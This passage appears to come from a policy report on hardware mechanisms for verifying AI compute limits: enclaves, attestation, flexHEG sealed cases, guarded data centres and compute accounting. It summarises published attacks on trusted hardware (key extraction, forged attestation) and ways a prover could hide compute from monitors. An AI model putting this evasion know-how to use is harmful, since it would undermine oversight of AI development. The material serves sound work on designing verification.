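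Attestation can also help outsiders test a secret model. A safety institute may not want a developer to see its questions about biological weapons, since the developer could train the model to pass. The developer doesn't want to hand over the model. In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe a pilot in which OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, worked with Anthropic and staff from what is now the UK AI Security Institute.

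Each organisation kept its secret files on its own servers and published a made-up version with the same format. A researcher wrote the test using the made-up files, and both organisations read and signed the code. They could also check the signed report from a rented H100 enclave. The real files then went to the enclave over an encrypted connection. The enclave ran the test, sent the result to the researcher and shut down.

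The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, even with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds. Preparing and approving the test took most of the remaining time, so the bottleneck was human work.

In place of secret files, the pilot used GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, and test data consisting of five rows from a public set of biology questions. The researcher could see the model's full structure, which a company would usually want to hide. The pilot showed that two organisations could agree on a test and run it this way. It did not test whether the enclave could keep out a determined attacker, or whether the method would work for a model spread over many GPUs.

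### What a valid report leaves out

A genuine report can still omit something important. The start-up record covers only what the chip measured, which may not include the separate files from which many programs read their settings. If an unmeasured setting turns off the log, servers with and without logging can send identical reports.

WhatsApp's service had a flaw of this general kind. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes 28 problems that the security firm found, eight of them serious. In one, the system loaded configuration files after taking its measurement, so the measurement did not cover them. heise online's *Writing Help* adds that the system at first made no security checks on the Nvidia GPUs that ran the AI. Meta fixed most of the critical flaws before launch. Meta made these mistakes while trying to build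 a secure system, but a prover that wanted to cheat could leave such gaps on purpose.

Even a complete record describes the machine only at start-up. An attacker who later takes control of the operating system could replace a program or change a setting without the record showing it. Tinfoil deals with part of this by including the configuration file in the measurement. A small program runs first, enforces the file's requirements, checks the GPUs and adds the results to the report. The report may also fail to describe the model that runs if the software hashes the model before converting its weights into the format it will use.

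A bigger gap is that the report covers only one virtual machine, and a modern server can run several of these separate systems on the same hardware. Even if the report is complete and the program behaves perfectly, the operator could start a second virtual machine with a forbidden model and no log. The first could not detect it, because TEEs keep programs from observing each other.

Gloria Z applies this to a site with 10,000 GPUs that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second. If the operator diverted 1% of that capacity, the secret work would reach 10²⁴ operations, the upper limit in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, in about 116 days. At a more realistic 40% of peak speed, it would take about 290 days to reach that limit, but under three days to pass 10²² operations, the point at which a run needs approval.

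To close the gap, the approved software would have to control the whole machine all the time. Many chips let their owners turn off secure boot. Baker and colleagues suggest removing that option, or adding a counter that advances whenever the chip runs without approved software. A meter could also record the chip's total work across all virtual machines, so that it can be compared with the certificates. Petrie's clock cycles would be a poor measure because they keep accumulating while a chip waits for work. Counting the arithmetic circuits' operations would be better, but detailed readings can reveal secrets about the program. Gloria Z lists this kind of accounting as a problem that still has no settled design.

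## Sealed servers and guarded buildings

A verifier can also protect ordinary AI chips by putting a sealed case around a server or guards around a building. This would help make up for current chips' weakness against physical attack, which Ansari links to security features that exist mainly to isolate cloud customers from one another.

A boundary also helps with the second virtual machine that a TEE can't detect. The data and instructions for any program on a sealed server have to cross the boundary at some point, and a monitor there can examine them.

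### An open processor in a sealed case

The most detailed proposal of this kind is flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposes sealing each AI chip and its memory in a tamper-proof case with a second, much simpler processor. This "guarantee processor" could read, block or encrypt any data passing between the AI chip and the outside world. Its design and software would be public. If someone tried to open the case, sensors would trigger a circuit that wiped the secret keys and ruined the AI chip.

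If an agreement limited the size of training runs, a run might go like this:

1. The developer declares which chips will exchange data.
2. Each guarantee processor checks that its chip may communicate with the others, either by asking an outside body or by consulting a stored list.
3. The processors create encryption keys and share them only with approved partners. Any other chip would receive unreadable data.
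4. As the chips train the model, the processors keep a signed count of the operations that have gone into it.
5. If the run finishes under the limit, the processors sign a certificate, which the developer can show to a verifier without revealing the model. If the count reaches the limit first, they block the run.

The guarantee processor can be far slower than the chip it checks. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) suggest making it fast enough to redo the work of one of the 192 computing units on a Blackwell chip, or about half a percent of the chip's computing power. That would be enough to spot-check the chip's arithmetic.

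The system is flexible because its rules are software. A set number of authorised parties must sign each new version. If five of seven key holders must sign, for example, any three can block a change. As in the CNAS plan, a chip could stop working if its software was out of date. Petrie and colleagues suggest requiring an update about every three months.

Owners might fear that this would force ever harsher rules on them. The proposal therefore lets chips return to a permanently approved basic version, which might limit only how many chips can work together. But owners could switch to the basic version to avoid any new rule they disliked, so it would have to be too strict for a leading developer to do its work under.

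### From a software update to an interlock

Petrie and Aarne compare four ways of adding these functions to AI chips. The quickest rely most on whatever security the chips already have.

| Method | How soon | What it can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software in a TEE on the server | Soonest, and companies already sell early versions | Prove what a job did | The owner can run other software instead |
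| New firmware, the built-in code that runs a chip | Fairly soon, with the maker's help | Stop a chip that has no current permission | A well-timed voltage pulse can make a chip accept altered firmware |
| Add-on hardware | Sooner than a chip redesign, and possible for existing chips | Monitor the chip and, in some designs, block it | An attacker may separate the add-on from the chip |
| Circuits in new chips | About 4 to 8 years | Monitor and block with the best access to data | Outsiders struggle to audit it, and it does nothing for older chips |

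Under the estimate for new chips, the redesign takes one to four years, and older chips then take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to stop being useful for the most advanced AI work. If a manufacturer had started when Petrie and Aarne published in April 2025, unprotected chips would remain useful for that work until at least the end of 2028, and perhaps until 2033.

An add-on processor could monitor an AI chip from outside its data path, for example by measuring power use or by reading the chip's memory through a spare slot in the server, but a skilled attacker might feed it false readings. To address this, Petrie and Aarne propose an "interlock", a component that forms the only route by which data and instructions can reach the AI chip. An interlock's design depends little on how the chip works inside, so engineers could fit one to an unfamiliar or untrusted chip.

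The interlock has to keep up with the traffic, and there is more traffic closer to the chip. An H100 exchanges about 3,000 gigabytes a second with its memory, 900 with neighbouring chips and 128 over the connection that leads to the wider network. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encryption takes about 75 simple operations per byte, so

*share of the chip's computing power = bytes per second × 75 ÷ operations per second.*

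An H100 can perform 1.98 × 10¹⁵ simple operations a second. Encrypting its memory traffic would take the equivalent of 11% of that computing power. Encrypting the links between neighbouring chips would take 3%, and encrypting the outside connection 0.5%.

These figures are a reason to put the interlock in the network card, the part that connects a server to the rest of the data centre. Outside firms can make replacement cards, and Amazon already uses its own cards as a security barrier between customers. But the card never handles the traffic between neighbouring chips, which travels over separate, faster links. The sealed case would therefore have to surround the whole group of linked chips, up to 72 in Nvidia's rack-sized machines. Big cloud companies would also have to replace networking equipment they designed for their own use.

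### Why proof needs a weaker case than enforcement

Suppose an owner secretly opens a device's tamper-evident case in March, runs a forbidden job until June, and has an inspection in July. The inspector finds the damage, so the verifier can treat it as a violation and reject every certificate since the last inspection. That is enough if the device is meant to prove compliance, but not if it is meant to prevent the job, because the forbidden model already exists.

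Automatic enforcement therefore needs a case that disables the chip before an attacker can reach the lock. The case can detect an attack by measuring the electrical properties of a fine wire mesh in its walls, which change if someone cuts or drills the mesh. Other sensors can watch for lasers, radiation, odd voltages or sudden changes in temperature. A battery keeps the sensors running when the owner unplugs the server.

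The case could also derive a secret key from the mesh's exact properties, so that damaging the mesh destroys the key. This needs no battery, but producing the key can take seconds, while some attacks require a response within milliseconds. For the loss of the key to stop the chip from working, the key would have to protect something the chip can't run without, such as its firmware. One leaked copy of that firmware could then make every chip an attacker had opened work again.

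Petrie and Aarne describe several ways to destroy the chip instead. Engineers could add capacitors, which store electric charge, to existing hardware to send a damaging surge through the chip. Thousands of tiny one-time switches inside the chip would destroy it more thoroughly, but they would require a new chip design. A more experimental idea is to coat the chip with nanothermite, a material that burns intensely when a small electrical pulse ignites it.

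Heat makes servers harder to seal. A current AI chip can give off 1,200 watts, so air or coolant has to pass through a wall that keeps out probes. Petrie and Aarne suggest metal-coated foam, which lets air through but leaves no straight path for a tool, or a sealed loop of coolant that passes its heat to a second loop at the wall.

Sealed cases have protected small encryption devices for decades. In 2025, four products from IBM and Private Machines held the highest rating under the US government's standard for such devices. Nobody had publicly broken them, although researchers had broken an older IBM model. Petrie and Aarne still think a state could probably defeat the best existing cases, but they can't estimate what it would cost per device.

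That falls short of the 2024 proposal, which aimed to resist tampering even by states. Longview Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)*, a 2025 call for research, also aims lower. It says designers probably can't stop an opponent who doesn't mind getting caught, and calls opponents who cheat in secret the "sweet spot" for this kind of hardware. On this evidence, a tamper-evident case backed by inspections is a reasonable goal for the next few years, but automatic enforcement against a determined state is not.

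A compliance-locked server is a sealed machine that will not run without evidence that its work follows the rules. Baker and colleagues propose it as a second defence against hidden sites, alongside tracking chips from the factory. The lock could require a licence issued only to declared sites, so a stolen server would stop working wherever it was taken. But traces of tampering are of little use at a hidden site, so the server needs a tamper-proof case, which nobody yet knows how to guarantee.

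### Guarded rooms and buildings

It is easier to guard a room than to seal a chip. Baker and colleagues describe a "trusted cluster", a small group of computers on which a verifier re-runs some of the prover's work or tests its models. The verifier controls the machines because it fears they could be rigged, and the prover controls the safeguards against theft.

The verifier supplies and secures the computers and operates them in an inner room. The prover controls the space outside that room. It can block radio signals with metal shielding, limit what travels over the cables, and search operators for storage devices as they leave. It also watches the operators at work and checks that their screens show only permitted information.

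As with leaks from a tapped data centre, limiting the flow of data protects a large model much better than it protects a password. If the prover knows which tests the verifier will run, it can reduce the remaining risk by predicting some of the results and looking for anything unexpected.

Guards and operators can take bribes, though Baker and colleagues point out that a prover already faces this risk in its own data centres. Scher and Thiergart estimate that a mutually trusted data centre is one to six years away. They think simpler measures, such as on-site staff with little outside contact, could work sooner if governments were willing to impose them.

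*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) describes a heavily guarded AI site. It calls for buildings that meet US intelligence agencies' rules for rooms holding secret material, with shielding against radio leaks and filtered power. Staff would enter through small lobbies with two sets of doors, which stop anyone from following them in. The machines holding protected models would sit in shielded racks and run only signed code, and data would stay encrypted except inside the AI chips.

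A standard like this protects a site's owner against outsiders. A verifier must also guard against the owner, so it would need its own people or instruments on the site. Few existing buildings would be a useful starting point. Harack and colleagues wrote in 2025 that experts did not believe any civilian AI data centre could withstand a serious attack by a state with strong hacking abilities.

Harack and colleagues also describe a way to leave the prover in control of its large data centre while holding back the results. Equipment at the site would encrypt each new model with two keys, one from the prover and one from the verifier. The encrypted model would go to the neutral data centre for testing, and the verifier would release its key only after the model passed.

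The prover would have a strong reason to cooperate, since it would already have paid to train the model. But if the agreement collapsed before the release, the prover might have to train the model again. The method also doesn't suit chatbot answers, which customers need to read immediately.

### What changes as the boundary grows

Harack and colleagues compare boundaries from a single chip to a whole data centre. The table applies their comparison to 100,000 chips, assuming 72 chips per rack and four racks per shipping container.

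| Boundary | Number needed | Data crossing it | People inside | Chips exposed by one breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One chip and its memory | 100,000 | Everything the chip exchanges with its neighbours | None | 1 |
| Rack | 1,389 | Traffic with other racks | Only technicians making repairs | 72 |
| Shipping container | 348 | Traffic with the outside network | None once sealed | 288 |
| Data centre | 1 | Users' requests, answers and file transfers | Operators, technicians and guards | Up to 100,000 |

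A larger boundary is easier to build because it doesn't have to fit tightly around a particular chip, and less data crosses it per chip. But it has more surface to attack and more people to monitor, and a single breach can do more damage.

Repairs are a particular problem for medium-sized boundaries. If 5% of chips fail each year, a sealed rack of 72 has a 97% chance of at least one failure within a year. The operator could include spare chips, just as solid-state drives include spare memory. Petrie and Aarne think this would work better in Nvidia's racks, where chips connect through central switches, than in Google's grids, where a failed chip disrupts the routes around it.

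The alternative is to open the rack while an inspector watches. At the same failure rate, 100,000 chips would need about 14 repairs a day. Harack and colleagues leave the cost of sending an inspector to every repair to future research.

The shipping container is meant for armed forces, which can't reveal where their computers are. Both sides would inspect the hardware and seal it inside the container, which the owner could then move anywhere. Sensors would keep reporting that the seal was intact, using a network that hid the container's location. If the reports stopped, the owner would have to bring the container back for inspection.

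A verifier might still find it by setting off an electromagnetic pulse or a small earthquake and timing the sensors' reaction. Harack and colleagues suggest shielding and less precise sensors as partial remedies, but they call the whole idea highly speculative.

An agreement could also use several boundaries at once. If monitors at each rack and at the edge of the building recorded the same traffic, a cheater would have to defeat both sets of monitors.

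### What exists so far

Petrie and colleagues reported in 2024 that work had begun on a flexHEG demonstration made from ordinary parts for less than $5,000 a unit. The demonstration was not intended to meet the full security requirements. The prototype that Petrie and Aarne described the following year used detailed power measurements, so it monitored the chip through a side channel rather than acting as an interlock.

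Most of the known funding has come from philanthropy. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) lists recommended grants from a $4.1 million round, about the price of 130 H100s. Amodo was to receive $1.2 million, the hardware security company TamperSec $461,000, and the company Earendil $1.3 million for two projects. Several universities were to share much of the rest. In its 2025 call for proposals, Longview Philanthropy asked for cases that would fit existing Nvidia chips and expected to award a further $2 million to $10 million.

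The Institute for Progress' *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* argues for a larger, publicly backed programme with open results. Some equipment for a guarded site might be cheap to try out. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration of their gateway, which would control the data leaving a building, to cost about as much as a few months' work by a small engineering team.

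As far as published work shows, no one has yet built the interlock, the compliance-locked AI server, the location-hiding container or the neutral data centre. In 2025 Baker and colleagues listed tamper-proof server cases and trusted clusters among the things still to be designed or built. Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for the data centres that companies planned to build before 2030. The 2027 target now looks unachievable for the full design.

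### An enclave that anyone can examine

FlexHEG would keep its keys and its users' data secret, but its design would be public. Inspectors could take apart a random sample of finished guarantee processors to see whether they matched the published plans. Owners could build each update from the published code. The device would send nothing out without its owner's permission and could work in a data centre with no internet connection.

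The case is harder to open to inspection in this way. The makers of the top-rated encryption devices publish little about their defences, probably because the details would help attackers. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, add that engineers have better methods for proving software correct than for proving a physical barrier secure. They think rival states may need to design a new case together and justify each choice to one another.

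States that couldn't work together might put one case inside another, each made by a different side. They might also install two guarantee processors and have the device lock if the processors' results differed. Each side could instead make the cases for the other side's chips, since it would want those cases to be hard to open. Aarne and Petrie would not have the sides make each other's guarantee processors, because a maker could hide a flaw that let it shut down its rival's chips.

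Cankaya's proposed network-tap design has a small enclave, but it also needs guards, access controls and inspections to make sure that the equipment is wired correctly. The two camps therefore agree on much of the security around the chips, but disagree about the guarantee processor, a shared digital chip of the kind Cankaya wants to avoid.

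## Can rivals trust hardware that neither can fully examine?

When two rivals share a chip, each has a reason to refuse one that the other supplies. The prover lets the chip handle secret models and data and fears that it will leak them, while the verifier relies on the chip's reports and fears that someone has rigged it to approve everything.

Testing a chip can't rule out tampering, because a rigged chip could behave perfectly until it receives a particular signal. If the signal were a number 128 binary digits long, testing every possibility at a billion a second would take about 10²² years. Studying the circuits is more reliable, but a modern processor has billions of transistors, or tiny switches, to examine. Cankaya would avoid the problem by keeping shared digital chips out of the design. The flexHEG proposal calls for publishing the chip's design and letting both sides inspect samples.

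### What can go wrong with a secure chip

Baker and colleagues list six obstacles to relying on the security features of AI chips:

1. The track record is mixed. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that held a high security certification.
2. Companies often neglect good practice. Academics who study hardware security said that chip makers rarely ask leading outside laboratories to attack their products.
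3. Security can slow a chip down or delay its release.
4. A rival may have designed or manufactured the chip.
5. A rival may control the building it sits in and the software around it.
6. Makers usually can't repair a flaw in the circuits after manufacture. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Better habits could improve the testing and, in time, the record. Baker and colleagues regard the other obstacles as inherent in high-performance chips.

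Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities that researchers discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies for protected computing and secure start-up. The number is hard to interpret because it depends partly on how hard people looked. Gloria Z argues that all complex systems have bugs and that a long list of them doesn't prove the whole approach is broken. The iPhone is an encouraging example. In the early 2010s people commonly bypassed its secure boot, but by 2024 the publicly known methods worked only on phones that hadn't been updated for several years.

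### Attacks on trusted chips in 2025 and 2026

An AI server's security depends on its CPU as well as its GPUs. Intel's trusted execution environments (TEEs) for CPUs are SGX and TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP. Since 2025, researchers have broken all three by installing cheap devices inside the server.

Battering RAM, published in 2025, got past the memory protection on Intel and AMD servers that use an older type of memory. The attack used a device that cost less than €50, according to KU Leuven, the Belgian university where much of the work took place. The attacker needs only limited physical access. According to SecurityWeek, Intel and AMD replied that their products are not meant to resist physical attacks. The researchers confirmed that no software or firmware update can fix the flaw. Intel advised customers to guard their machines and pointed to an extra protection on some of its processors.

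TEE.fail followed in October 2025 and worked on servers with current memory. Researchers used equipment costing under $1,000 to extract the keys that Intel processors use to sign attestation reports. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on a research forum, puts the time at about 15 minutes. It adds that a forged report full of nonsensical values passed at Intel's highest trust level. The attack also undermined AMD's protection and Nvidia's attestation for GPUs. According to The Hacker News (2025), there was no evidence that anyone had used the attack outside research, and AMD said it had no plans to provide a fix. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeated that such attacks were out of scope.

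*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that broke protections from both Intel and AMD. On Intel's TDX, the researchers got a system running software they chose to pass attestation as a trusted one. The attacker must control the server's software and make one brief visit to install a small circuit board. The parts for the attack cost $159. The researchers told Intel and AMD before disclosing it publicly in September 2026.

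The makers' replies are reasonable for products that protect a cloud company's customers. *TEE Anchor* (2026) notes that tightly guarded data centres resist these attacks better, because the attacker has to reach the machine. But a verifier suspects the company or state that runs the data centre and controls its guards. De Meulemeester and colleagues list dishonest technicians, tampering in transit and legal orders as ways to reach a server, none of which a prover needs because it already owns the server.

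Inspectors might find a device that is still in place, but an attacker who has copied a signing key can remove the device and keep using the key. One unwatched evening could be enough time to copy it. Seals and cameras would therefore have to protect each server from the day it was built, and inspectors could not easily restore trust in a server left unsealed for a week.

A lasting repair requires new hardware, according to *TEE Anchor*. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) explains that the weakness arises partly because these processors omit one safeguard so that their encryption can cover a server's large memory. Amir's *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* (2026) reports that AMD has started building protection against physical attacks into the silicon of some chips. That protects the back of the chip, but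 the three attacks above targeted the memory beside it.

Other attacks need no physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) used only software to extract the secret from which an AMD server chip derives its attestation key. *Mior* (2026) describes another software-only attack on AMD's SEV-SNP, which let an attacker read and change protected memory or forge attestation reports. In *SKYFALL*, privileged software recovered data from AMD's protected virtual machines. AMD listed that flaw in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, which Intel didn't do for TEE.fail. A prover normally controls the software on its own servers, so tighter physical security would not stop attacks like these.

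An attestation report can mislead even when nobody has broken the chip. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on a widely used way of combining attestation with an encrypted connection. The protocol proves what software is running but not which machine is running it, so a user could check a genuine server and then send data to a malicious one. The researchers tried seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented this. Meta's service for WhatsApp was among those affected. A verifier could likewise receive a valid report about one machine while a different one does the work.

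Chipmakers can also drop a feature for commercial reasons. Xeon 7 will be Intel's last processor with SGX, according to LeMagIT's *Processeurs : Intel annonce la fin de son chiffrement historique* (2026), and Intel attributes the change to how customers use the cloud. An agreement that depended on SGX would need a replacement within a few years.

### The maker, the factory and the keys

A verifier accepts an attestation report because the chip's maker has certified the key that signed it. Gloria Z points out that anyone who can certify keys could in principle produce valid reports about any software without a chip.

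Control of the chip maker's keys can matter as much as the quality of the chip. Suppose China wants to verify American data centres full of Nvidia GPUs. The American government could order Nvidia to certify a key stored on an ordinary computer, which could then produce validly signed reports about chips that don't exist. Nobody would have to open a server, and forging reports for 100,000 chips would take little more effort than for one. The United States would have the same worry about Huawei's chips in China.

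The key that signs software updates is just as sensitive. Whoever holds it can make a chip accept a program that leaks the prover's data or sends the verifier false reports. Baker and colleagues suggest cancelling the maker's key and transferring its authority. But if the verifier alone received that authority, the prover would have to fear the verifier's updates instead of the maker's. Joint signing, as in the flexHEG proposal, would avoid this, although either side could then block an urgent repair.

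People at every stage of a chip's life have some opportunity to tamper with it.

| Who | What they could do | What might expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip designer | Put a hidden switch in the plans | Close study of the plans |
| Factory | Add circuits that aren't in the plans | Comparing finished chips with the plans |
| Holder of the certifying key | Certify a key that belongs to no real chip | Comparing certificates with an inspector's count at the factory |
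| Holder of the update key | Approve software that spies or lies | Publishing every update before chips accept it |
| Shipping company | Swap a part or add a device | Seals, and X-rays on arrival |
| Data-centre operator | Fit a device inside a server | Seals, cameras and surprise visits |

Counting chips at the factory would help against invented chips, but it could not show whether the maker had kept copies of real chips' keys. Each chip could instead derive its key from tiny physical irregularities in its own circuits, so the maker never has to install one. Gloria Z also suggests using keys from several parties, and considers trust in the maker's keys the biggest remaining question.

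Measured start-up has a similar weak point. The first program to run reports its own hash, so a malicious version could report the hash of the legitimate one instead. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors physically examine the small memory that holds this program.

### A warhead checker built from an Apple IIe

Nuclear inspectors faced the same problem decades earlier. An inspector can use radiation to confirm that an object is a real warhead, but a detailed reading would reveal how the weapon works. Researchers tried to build "information barriers", which take the reading and show only pass or fail. The host must be sure that the device reveals nothing else, and the inspector must be sure that it has no hidden switch that lets the host fake a pass.

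Kütt and Glaser (2019) report in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* that about thirty years of work had produced no widely accepted device. Most designers wanted simplicity but didn't achieve it. One system, developed to support a joint project between the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency, used five computers, and its successor ran Windows XP. An inspector might also want to take the device apart after the inspection, but it could still contain the host's secrets.

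Kütt and Glaser built their warhead inspection device around the MOS 6502, a 1970s processor with 4,237 transistors, inside an Apple IIe home computer from the early 1980s. Such a weak processor has very little room for hidden functions. It is also implausible that its designers planted a flaw to defeat an inspection system designed forty years later. Enthusiasts have since photographed the 6502, worked out its complete circuit and built a working copy from individual transistors.

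The device works in four steps:

1. A standard detector counts gamma rays from a reference warhead and sorts them by energy. The result is a template, which stays secret.
2. The detector does the same for the warhead under inspection until it has 262,144 counts. At the expected rate of about 2,000 a second, this takes a little over two minutes.
3. The Apple IIe groups the counts into 12 energy bands and compares them with the template.
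4. If the difference is below a limit that both sides have agreed, the warhead passes.

The comparison uses a standard statistical test:

*difference score = sum over all 12 bands of (new count − template count)² ÷ template count.*

If the template has 20,000 counts in one band and the new reading has 21,000, that band adds 50 to the score. Chance alone would typically add about 1. The whole program takes up about 4,000 bytes, less than two pages of plain text.

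Kütt and Glaser tested the device on small laboratory sources instead of a weapon. Radioactive cobalt represented the genuine warhead, and the same cobalt with a little caesium represented a fake. They measured each 150 times. The two sets of scores were clearly distinct, so the device could detect a small difference in 2 to 3 minutes. In a separate comparison, its readings were essentially identical to those from a modern detector system.

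The experiment showed that a very simple computer can do the job. It didn't test whether two governments would accept the device, or whether a skilled opponent could rig it. Kütt and Glaser still had to find a way to confirm that a particular 6502 was genuine, perhaps by X-raying it or establishing its age. They were also considering storing the program and template on punched cards, which people can inspect more easily than electronic memory.

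### Why old processors can't check AI

The 6502 in the Apple IIe runs at about a million ticks a second. Even if it did one useful operation per tick, it would need nearly 32 years to repeat what an H100 can do in one second. It is too slow even for a network tap, because a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 12.5 billion bytes a second. Keeping up at one byte per tick would take at least 12,500 of these processors.

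In their earlier talk *Vintage Verification*, Glaser and Kutt (2018) acknowledged that old hardware limits performance and requires highly optimised software. Those limits are acceptable for comparing 12 numbers, but re-running an AI model takes billions of operations for every word. The argument for trusting hardware because of its age doesn't carry over either, since any chip fast enough to re-run a model was made when governments already had reasons to tamper with chips.

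A very simple processor could still do small jobs, such as comparing the final verdicts from several larger machines. Rivals could examine that processor thoroughly, but they would also need a reason to trust the machines that produced the verdicts.

### Making a modern chip easier to trust

Supporters of secure hardware think rivals could trust an AI chip without understanding every transistor. They would make the security-critical part small and publish its design, and the rest of the chip could stay secret, at least in principle. Gloria Z lists OpenTitan, Caliptra and Tropic Square as established projects that produce open chip designs, and notes that some open designs are already in commercial products such as Chromebooks.

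Baker and colleagues warn that an open module might be a decoy, a perfect copy of the published design that doesn't control anything. The verifier would therefore also have to examine the module's connections to the rest of the chip, and the more of the chip it had to see, the more trade secrets the maker would have to reveal. They think this exposure may matter less than it seems, partly because thieves have reportedly already taken much of the design of leading AI chips.

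Rivals also need to know that finished chips match the plans. A laboratory can strip a chip layer by layer and photograph each layer with an electron microscope. It must then check that the photographs match the published layout and that the layout does only what the design says. The chip industry already uses these methods to investigate failures and patent disputes. Modern chips can have up to 100 layers, so Baker and colleagues suggest examining only the security module and doing much of the work in parallel.

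The number of chips an examiner must destroy depends on how the tampering happened. If the flaw is in the design, every chip has it, and one chip is enough for an examiner who can recognise it. If someone has altered only 1% of the chips, the examiner needs about 300 chosen at random for a 95% chance of including at least one altered chip. At $31,000 each, that would destroy $9.3 million worth of H100s. If only one chip in a thousand is altered, the cost is about $93 million, which is less than 0.2% of the value of a fleet the size of OpenAI's, excluding laboratory costs. The sample provides no assurance if the prover can influence which chips are picked.

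Another option is to run the same check on devices from separate suppliers and compare the results. Baker and colleagues think this suits equipment that the verifier owns, since it can buy from companies it trusts. Suppose three devices each have an independent 10% chance of being rigged. The chance that all three are rigged is only 0.1%, which should reassure a verifier worried about false approvals. But the chance that at least one is rigged is 27%, and one rigged device may be enough to steal the prover's secrets. More devices therefore help the prover only if shielding and guards stop them from leaking data out of the room. The risks may also not be independent, because different suppliers often use the same factories.

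Trusted hardware is easier to defend when the opponent is weaker than a state. An American regulator checking an American AI company has less reason to worry about Nvidia's keys, because the company being checked doesn't control them. A smuggler trying to fool a location check would need the key from the GPU itself, whereas TEE.fail extracted keys from Intel processors.

Even so, recent attacks have made it harder to argue that ordinary companies lack the means to cheat. A run of 10²⁴ operations would take about 37 eight-chip servers 100 days, and fitting all of them with DDRop boards, one per server, would cost less than $6,000 in parts. The risk that an employee might talk or an inspector might find a broken seal would be more likely to deter a company than that expense. The chip's security would therefore depend on the same people and seals as physical inspection does.

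### AI as attacker and tester

AI is getting better at finding security flaws, which helps people who want to break a chip as well as those who want to fix it. Gloria Z expects this to raise the standard that secure hardware must meet and to speed up the work of meeting it. Baker and colleagues suggest that AI tools could search disclosed designs for vulnerabilities. AI could also reduce the cost of formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a design meets its specification. These proofs take a lot of labour and are hard to apply to complicated systems, which is another reason to keep the trusted part small.

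A tester who finds a flaw before manufacture can change the design, but an attacker who finds one in the finished circuits may be able to use it until the owner replaces the chip. Each improvement in AI therefore puts older chips at greater risk, including those that passed every test available when they were made. A maker could reduce the danger by having the best current AI models attack a design before production, but a rival would have to trust the maker's report of the results. With an open design, each side could run the search with its own models.

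AI might also find weaknesses in the mathematics that secure chips rely on. Attestation depends on digital signatures, so if someone learned to forge them, a verifier could not trust attestation reports until makers had replaced the signature method. If the method were built into a chip's circuits, the owner might have to replace the chip.

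## How much forbidden computing each approach could miss

Even if rivals trusted every device in a monitoring system, the system would still miss some computing. The share it can safely miss depends partly on the size of the site, because 1% of a very large site is a lot of computing.

### What 1% of a site can do

In the earlier example of a site with 10,000 chips, an operator who secretly diverted 1% of the capacity could reach the draft treaty's upper limit of 10²⁴ operations in about 116 days at peak speed, or 290 days at 40% of peak. For any site,

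*time = limit ÷ (number of chips × speed × hidden share).*

At a site with 200,000 of the same chips, 1% of the capacity would reach the limit in about six days at peak speed, or two weeks at 40% of peak.

The table gives the share of a site's chips that an operator would have to hide to reach a limit within a year, if those chips run at 40% of peak speed.

| Chips at the site | Hidden share that reaches 10²⁴ operations | Hidden share that reaches 10²⁶ operations |
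|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.8% | 79% |
| 200,000 | 0.04% | 4% |
| 1.7 million (OpenAI's estimated fleet, if it were one site) | 0.005% | 0.5% |

A 5% margin of error would be small enough to enforce a limit of 10²⁶ operations at the smallest site, but slightly too large at the 200,000-chip site. It would be too large at every site to enforce a limit of 10²⁴.

### Where compute accounting goes wrong

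Any error in compute accounting gives a cheat room to hide work.

The largest uncertainty is how efficiently the chips ran. During training, chips often recalculate intermediate results instead of storing them. A power meter registers the repeated work, but the prover may declare each operation only once, and so could pass off hidden work as recalculation. The verifier could cap the amount of recalculation it accepts, but a strict cap would slow honest training.

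A verifier could instead assume that every job ran as efficiently as possible, but then an honest operator with slow software could not account for all its chip-hours. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier could help such an operator speed up its software, though this would mean giving technology to a rival.

A prover with different kinds of chips can also hide computing by declaring an inefficient assignment of jobs. Suppose one server can do either 100 units of job A or 200 of job B in an hour, while another can do 200 of A or 100 of B. The prover declares 100 units of each job and assigns each to the server that is worse at it, which appears to fill both servers for the hour. It then secretly swaps the jobs and finishes them in half an hour, leaving both servers free for the other half. The verifier can prevent this by requiring a roughly efficient assignment of jobs to chips.

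A meter on a building's main supply is too far from the chips to detect a small hidden job. At a site with 10,000 H100s, the hidden 1% draws about 125 kilowatts, and the cooling system's power use could easily change by that much on a hot afternoon. A sensor on every chip would avoid this problem, but a large agreement might then need millions of sensors.

Encryption similarly limits network taps, because a tap's copy of encrypted traffic is of little use unless the prover shares the key, and sharing it could weaken the prover's own security. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes a way around this. The verifier records a commitment to the encrypted traffic, then challenges the prover to show that a permitted computation predicts a randomly chosen output. The better the prediction, the less room the output has for hidden results from a secret job.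 This method limits what the prover can send out of the site but doesn't stop the chips there from running a secret job.

### What a power meter can rule out

The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) listed the amount of computing, and its split between training and ordinary use, among the things inspectors could verify already or soon. Later experiments suggest that the amount is much harder to verify than the split.

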